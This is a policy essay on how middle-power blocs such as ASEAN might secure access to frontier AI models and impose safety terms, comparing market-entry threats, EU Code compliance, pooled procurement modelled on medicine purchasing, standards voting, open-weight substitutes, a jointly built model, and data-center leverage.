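Anton Leicht expects threats to close a market to become less effective with repeated use. Leicht thinks Europe's earlier technology rules spread because few politicians were paying attention, and argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that companies had organized their work around Europe's privacy law before strong opposition formed. Later laws of this kind meet opposition sooner, and a developer that dislikes one can now turn to Washington for help. Leicht praises the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice but doubts that Europe could enforce any part of it that became a real burden.

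He also thinks the attempt does harm, because a government that uses its influence to make models safer for the whole world has less left for its own citizens, and because American politicians come to see safety rules as foreign interference.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht instead wants governments to secure access to the best models through long-term agreements with developers. These would guarantee service to the state and set basic terms for private customers. They should protect against price rises, suppliers diverting scarce computing power to other customers, and a complete cutoff. The ability to switch suppliers is enough to guard against price rises, but guarding against a cutoff may require secure national data centers and a weaker model in reserve. To get good terms, states should negotiate jointly and use whatever the AI industry needs from them as leverage.

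His objection is persuasive for market-entry rules that would make a developer retrain its models. He argues that such a rule amounts to control over development when the developer needs the market and can't practically make a separate version for it. Neither is usually true when a bloc like ASEAN asks for incident reports. xAI also made its promises to three Southeast Asian governments in 2026, when AI was already a prominent political issue, although those promises were easy to keep.

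Access also doesn't address the dangers that come from training, which are the main reason Hacker and colleagues want states to cooperate on rules. A customer with guaranteed service still gets whatever level of safety the developer has chosen. A contract would not have kept Anthropic's models available in June 2026 either, because the American government had restricted them. But states can seek both access and rules, since an access agreement can include safety terms.

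### Accepting compliance with the EU Code

A bloc could let developers sell their models on the condition that they show they comply with the EU's Code of Practice. None of the four blocs has done this yet. Developers would send regulators the risk reports they already write for the EU's AI Office, so meeting the condition would cost them very little. In the earlier invented example, each state put $24 million of profit at stake, so a single state could secure the reports if sending them cost $5 million a year. Pooling would then matter mainly for sharing the experts who read the reports and for punishing developers that submit false ones.

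This approach takes few resources, but the bloc gives up control over what developers test. Under the Code, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Sexual deepfakes are not among them. Grok users posted large numbers of such images on X months after xAI said it would sign the Code's safety chapter. A bloc that cared about deepfakes, or about medical advice in Thai, would also need its own tests.

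If the EU weakens the Code, the bloc's condition weakens too, and the bloc has no vote on the change. The condition also fails for companies that have no reports to show. Meta hasn't signed the Code, and DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that European law did not apply to it. When a developer releases a model in Europe later than elsewhere, the bloc must either wait or accept the model without the reports.

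A sensible compromise would be to accept European test results for dangers that are the same everywhere and test locally for the rest. This resembles the cooperative relationship between regulators that Crum contrasts with the Brussels Effect.

### Buying together

Governments can also bargain as customers, as small states have long done for medicines. The Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States has run a joint purchasing service since 1986. OECS (2015) reports that the service invited selected suppliers to bid for 840 products, financed itself with an 11% surcharge and obtained prices about 20% lower. If members pay the surcharge on top of the lower price, they save about 11% overall.

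Nine governments take part in the Caribbean scheme for buying medicines. According to *Financing the transition*, each commits part of its medicine budget in advance to a fund at the regional central bank, so suppliers can expect prompt payment. The article puts the average price reduction at about 15%, but that figure comes from reviews that also cover the Strategic Fund of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which buys medicines for countries across the Americas. *TRIPS, the Doha Declaration and increasing access to medicines* reports that the Caribbean scheme cut spending on medicines by 44%, which can't be compared directly with the 15% reduction in prices.

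*Global mechanisms to improve affordability of high-priced medicines* reports that prices for common HIV treatments fell much further, by more than 80% between 2004 and 2008. Large organizations were pooling their purchases in those years, but the World Health Organization was also approving generic versions, which increased competition.

The best evidence on how competition among suppliers affects pooled purchasing comes from *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2020), a study of sales of forty medicines in seven countries from 2015 to 2017. In the Philippines, Serbia and South Africa, the government bought some drugs centrally and left hospitals to buy others, so the researchers could compare similar drugs within one country. Central purchasing lowered prices considerably, but by less when a few suppliers dominated the market, and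 not at all when there was only one.

Most of the pooled purchases studied were made within one country, which is easier to organize than a purchase by several governments. Malaysia's ministries, for example, saved 17.7% when they bought 82 medicines together, according to Malaysia's Ministry of Health. Of the 44 studies in *A systematic review of pooled procurement of medicines and vaccines* (Parmaksiz, Pisani and colleagues, 2022), only six concerned pools of several countries, and very few described failures. The average saving reported for regional schemes may therefore be too high. Prices can even rise if a member with a poor payment record joins.

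#### Would it work for AI?

An open-weight model resembles a generic drug, because several companies can host the same model and compete on price. A bloc could invite them to bid and require the winner to run a filter, test each update and report incidents. The newest closed models are more like patented drugs. A few developers offer rough equivalents, so a joint buyer should have some bargaining power, but less than it would have when buying access to an open-weight model.

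Governments would also have to decide whether lower prices or safety terms matter more to them. Suppose ASEAN's governments spend $100 million a year with one developer, and half of that is profit. The developer could pay for a $40 million safety test and still earn $10 million. If the governments also demanded a 15% discount, its profit before the test would fall to $35 million, less than the cost of the test, and it would do better to refuse the contract. Ministries that negotiate only on price could use up the bargaining power they needed for safety terms.

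A large contract is also harder to move to another supplier. If twenty health ministries left one developer at once, they would need a rival with enough spare computing capacity. The developer would have trouble replacing them too, so in theory either side could gain from the larger contract, as Dubois and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

Some members of the four blocs have negotiated jointly before. Mercosur and Andean Community countries have done so for expensive medicines, according to *Public procurement of medicines*. Singapore and Rwanda promoted a similar idea for AI in their *AI Playbook for Small States*, which they presented at the United Nations in September 2024. They wrote it for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, most with fewer than ten million people. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes the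 playbook's message as sovereignty through coalitions that combine demand and talent.

The Playbook doesn't commit anyone to buy anything, and the Forum leaves out the largest customers, such as Indonesia and Brazil. It could still help very small states share contract terms and experts. Savings on medicines depended on governments forecasting their needs and committing money in advance. Brookings likewise recommends binding, reciprocal procurement among middle powers. Without a binding commitment, a developer could offer one ministry a private discount and leave the others with a smaller contract.

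### Voting together on technical standards

In many international standards bodies, including the well-known International Organization for Standardization (ISO), Uruguay's vote counts as much as that of the United States. A draft ISO standard generally passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A coalition of small states could therefore block a weak AI standard with just over a quarter of the votes, but it would need many allies to pass a strong one.

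A standard can become powerful when a large market uses it. Hacker and colleagues point to Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, under which regulators presume that a company complies if it follows a recognized standard. A small state that influenced the standard could affect what companies do to sell in Europe, even if they cared little about the small state's market. The state's own rules would also become cheaper to meet, because developers would already have done the work. The US government would find it harder to call a test discriminatory if the American member of ISO had helped to write it.

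However, European standards bodies prepare most of the standards that count under the Act, and the four blocs have no vote in those bodies. Their votes on international standards matter under the Act only when the European bodies adopt those standards. Writing an international standard commonly takes about three years, and experts who work for large companies supply much of the detail. A government that sends nobody to the meetings can vote on the final text but has little say in what it contains.

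Standards are also voluntary until a law or contract requires them. At a New Delhi panel summarized in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, accepted that small states can't dictate rules for systems built elsewhere. She saw a role for them in testing and in turning research into policy, much as aviation authorities use research and simulations to decide how far apart planes must stay.

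Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, sees auditing and certifying AI models as a source of influence. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so trust depends on the institutions that do this work. The United States and China have trouble verifying each other's claims, which gives countries such as Singapore, South Korea and India a chance to act as intermediaries. A certificate from Singapore would be worth more to a developer if it opened both American-aligned and Chinese-aligned markets. But Singapore could lose its role as an intermediary if it joined a bloc in threatening to shut out one side's companies.

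### Finding a better substitute

A bloc's threat to block a closed model is more credible if its hospitals and banks have something else to use. Open-weight models are the cheapest option, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is one of the most capable. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the model's weights under a license that lets other companies run it on their own computers.

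Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models in the British and American governments' tests of hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also compares it with GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
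| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 or 7 for the two best |
| Full control of the target program, in 41 tasks | 0 | – | 20 on average |

The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The results concern only hacking, so they don't show how much a bank would lose by using K3 to answer customers.

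Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones on cyber tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek's model was also cheaper than an older Claude model with similar abilities, at $0.28 a task compared with $12.50 on tasks that both could solve reliably.

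In the earlier invented example, ten states would block a service only if they expected it to cause at least $300 million of harm. If their substitute were worth $1.9 billion a year instead of $1.7 billion, that threshold would fall to $100 million. But the bloc must subtract any harm the substitute causes from its value, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A bloc that replaced a closed model with K3 for safety reasons might end up with a more dangerous model.

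A state that downloads a model also needs the computers to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 specialized chips working together. They estimate that running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services would cost a country between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise governments to store the weights themselves and practice switching to them, because Washington might restrict Chinese models and Beijing might stop releasing new ones. Several small states could share the computers, but each would need a guarantee that the host country would not cut it off.

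#### A shared frontier model

Some writers want countries outside the United States and China to build a frontier model together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries could share the large cost of training, then run the model separately under their own laws. The article says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It cites the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as successful joint projects.

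The article puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a serious project would cost about $500 billion over four years. This figure is much larger because it covers years of experiments, the computers for them, and everything else a new company would need.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
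|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | $275–300bn |
| Payments and subsidies to keep political support | $80bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Existing AI companies' teams and technology | $25bn |
| Rented computers until the new ones are ready | $25bn |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13bn |
| Foreign AI agents to speed up the work | $3bn |

Leicht warns that he is no expert on chips and that his figures are rough, but $125 billion a year would be about 3% of ASEAN's output, or 0.9% of the four blocs' combined output. He names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders. Other countries could contribute money in return for guaranteed access, without full voting rights. Members of the four blocs would then have a third supplier, but they would still depend on a model that others controlled.

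The project would also need American chips. Leicht suggests that its members should threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington stops chip sales, though he admits that this would be very risky. He doesn't think a cheaper model a few months behind the frontier would solve the problem. Countries can buy American models while they remain available, and if Washington cuts off access, the cheaper model's developers can no longer learn from them. He ends the essay doubting that governments would ever pay for the project, but he appears more supportive in a 2026 interview that Reed summarizes.

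Leicht's argument is stronger for defense than for bargaining over a chatbot. To threaten credibly, a bloc needs only a substitute its citizens would accept temporarily, and a good open-weight model may already be enough for much office work.

### Minerals, energy and data-center sites

Several members of the four blocs produce materials that the electronics industry needs. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, Indonesia more than half of its nickel, and Chile and Peru together about a third of its copper. The Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, and the price more than doubled.

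A ban on cobalt exports would hurt carmakers and phone companies long before it affected OpenAI, because AI developers don't buy cobalt. Refiners, many of them Chinese, sell it mainly to battery makers. Copper matters more for data centers, but many countries mine it. A threat to withhold minerals would also bring the developers' home government into the dispute. Malaysia promised not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals to the United States in a 2025 trade agreement, which it has since declared void.

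The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, yet guywj concedes in *The Future's Not Set* that this gave Europe almost no leverage over American export controls. Washington could respond with pressure over security, finance and trade. No mineral gives any of the four blocs a position as strong as ASML's.

Data centers offer more promising leverage because AI companies need them directly. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt site at nearly $40 billion, about forty times the middle estimate of OpenAI's yearly revenue from ASEAN. Before construction, the investor can compare offers from Malaysia, Kenya and Brazil and choose the country that asks for least, but once the site is built, the building and its power lines can't move. Economists call this an *obsolescing bargain*, because the host country can push to change the original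 terms after the investor has spent the money.

Members could agree in advance on minimum terms for every large data center, such as incident reports and reserved computing time for public services, following the approach of the Andean Pact's Decision 24. A shortage of computing capacity weakens a bloc's threat to close its market but makes its land and electricity more valuable.

However, a host country that broke its promises would scare off later investors. It would also often punish the wrong company, since many developers rent their computers from others. And a local site doesn't guarantee access to models. The American order of June 2026 covered foreign users anywhere, so Malaysians could not have used even a model running in Malaysia.

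Even rich countries have accepted conditions to host AI infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it had to accept American export rules and limits on cooperation with China to get a five-gigawatt AI campus. Kenya offers geothermal power but still depends on foreign hardware and platforms.

Yew and colleagues compare such deals with the concessions through which Western oil companies once controlled large areas of the Middle East. Oil-producing states later gained control of their oil and coordinated production. The comparison works better for electricity and land than for AI itself, which the foreign company sells rather than buys. A government can take over an oil field, but if it seized a data center, it would get computers that soon became outdated and no right to the newest models.

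### A wider coalition

guywj proposes that middle powers pool their strongest assets to bargain for access before they spend $500 billion on a model of their own. A list by the investor Judith Dada, which guywj cites, includes Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. No asset on it belongs to a member of the four blocs. They could contribute customers and data-center sites, and their 11% of world output would bring a coalition with the EU to about 29%.

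A larger market would make it easier to demand changes to a model, but guywj accepts that Washington might get the members to defect one by one. Leicht sees the same danger in a more extreme plan by the AI safety organizations Conjecture and ControlAI, in which middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Each government would gain a lot by defecting, and the group would have no easy way to back down.

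Interest in a coalition is growing. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, policy experts called for middle powers to set safety rules together, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. One adviser said that nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development today, and gave this as a reason to build a coalition. Carney had reportedly agreed that week that the United States could lead one.

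China is making its own offer of cooperation. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July President Xi Jinping promised to cooperate with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World AI Cooperation Organization. A country with invitations from both Washington and Beijing can ask each for better terms. But its neighbors may get different invitations, and a government that has accepted one side's computers or models will find it harder to join others in threatening that side's companies.
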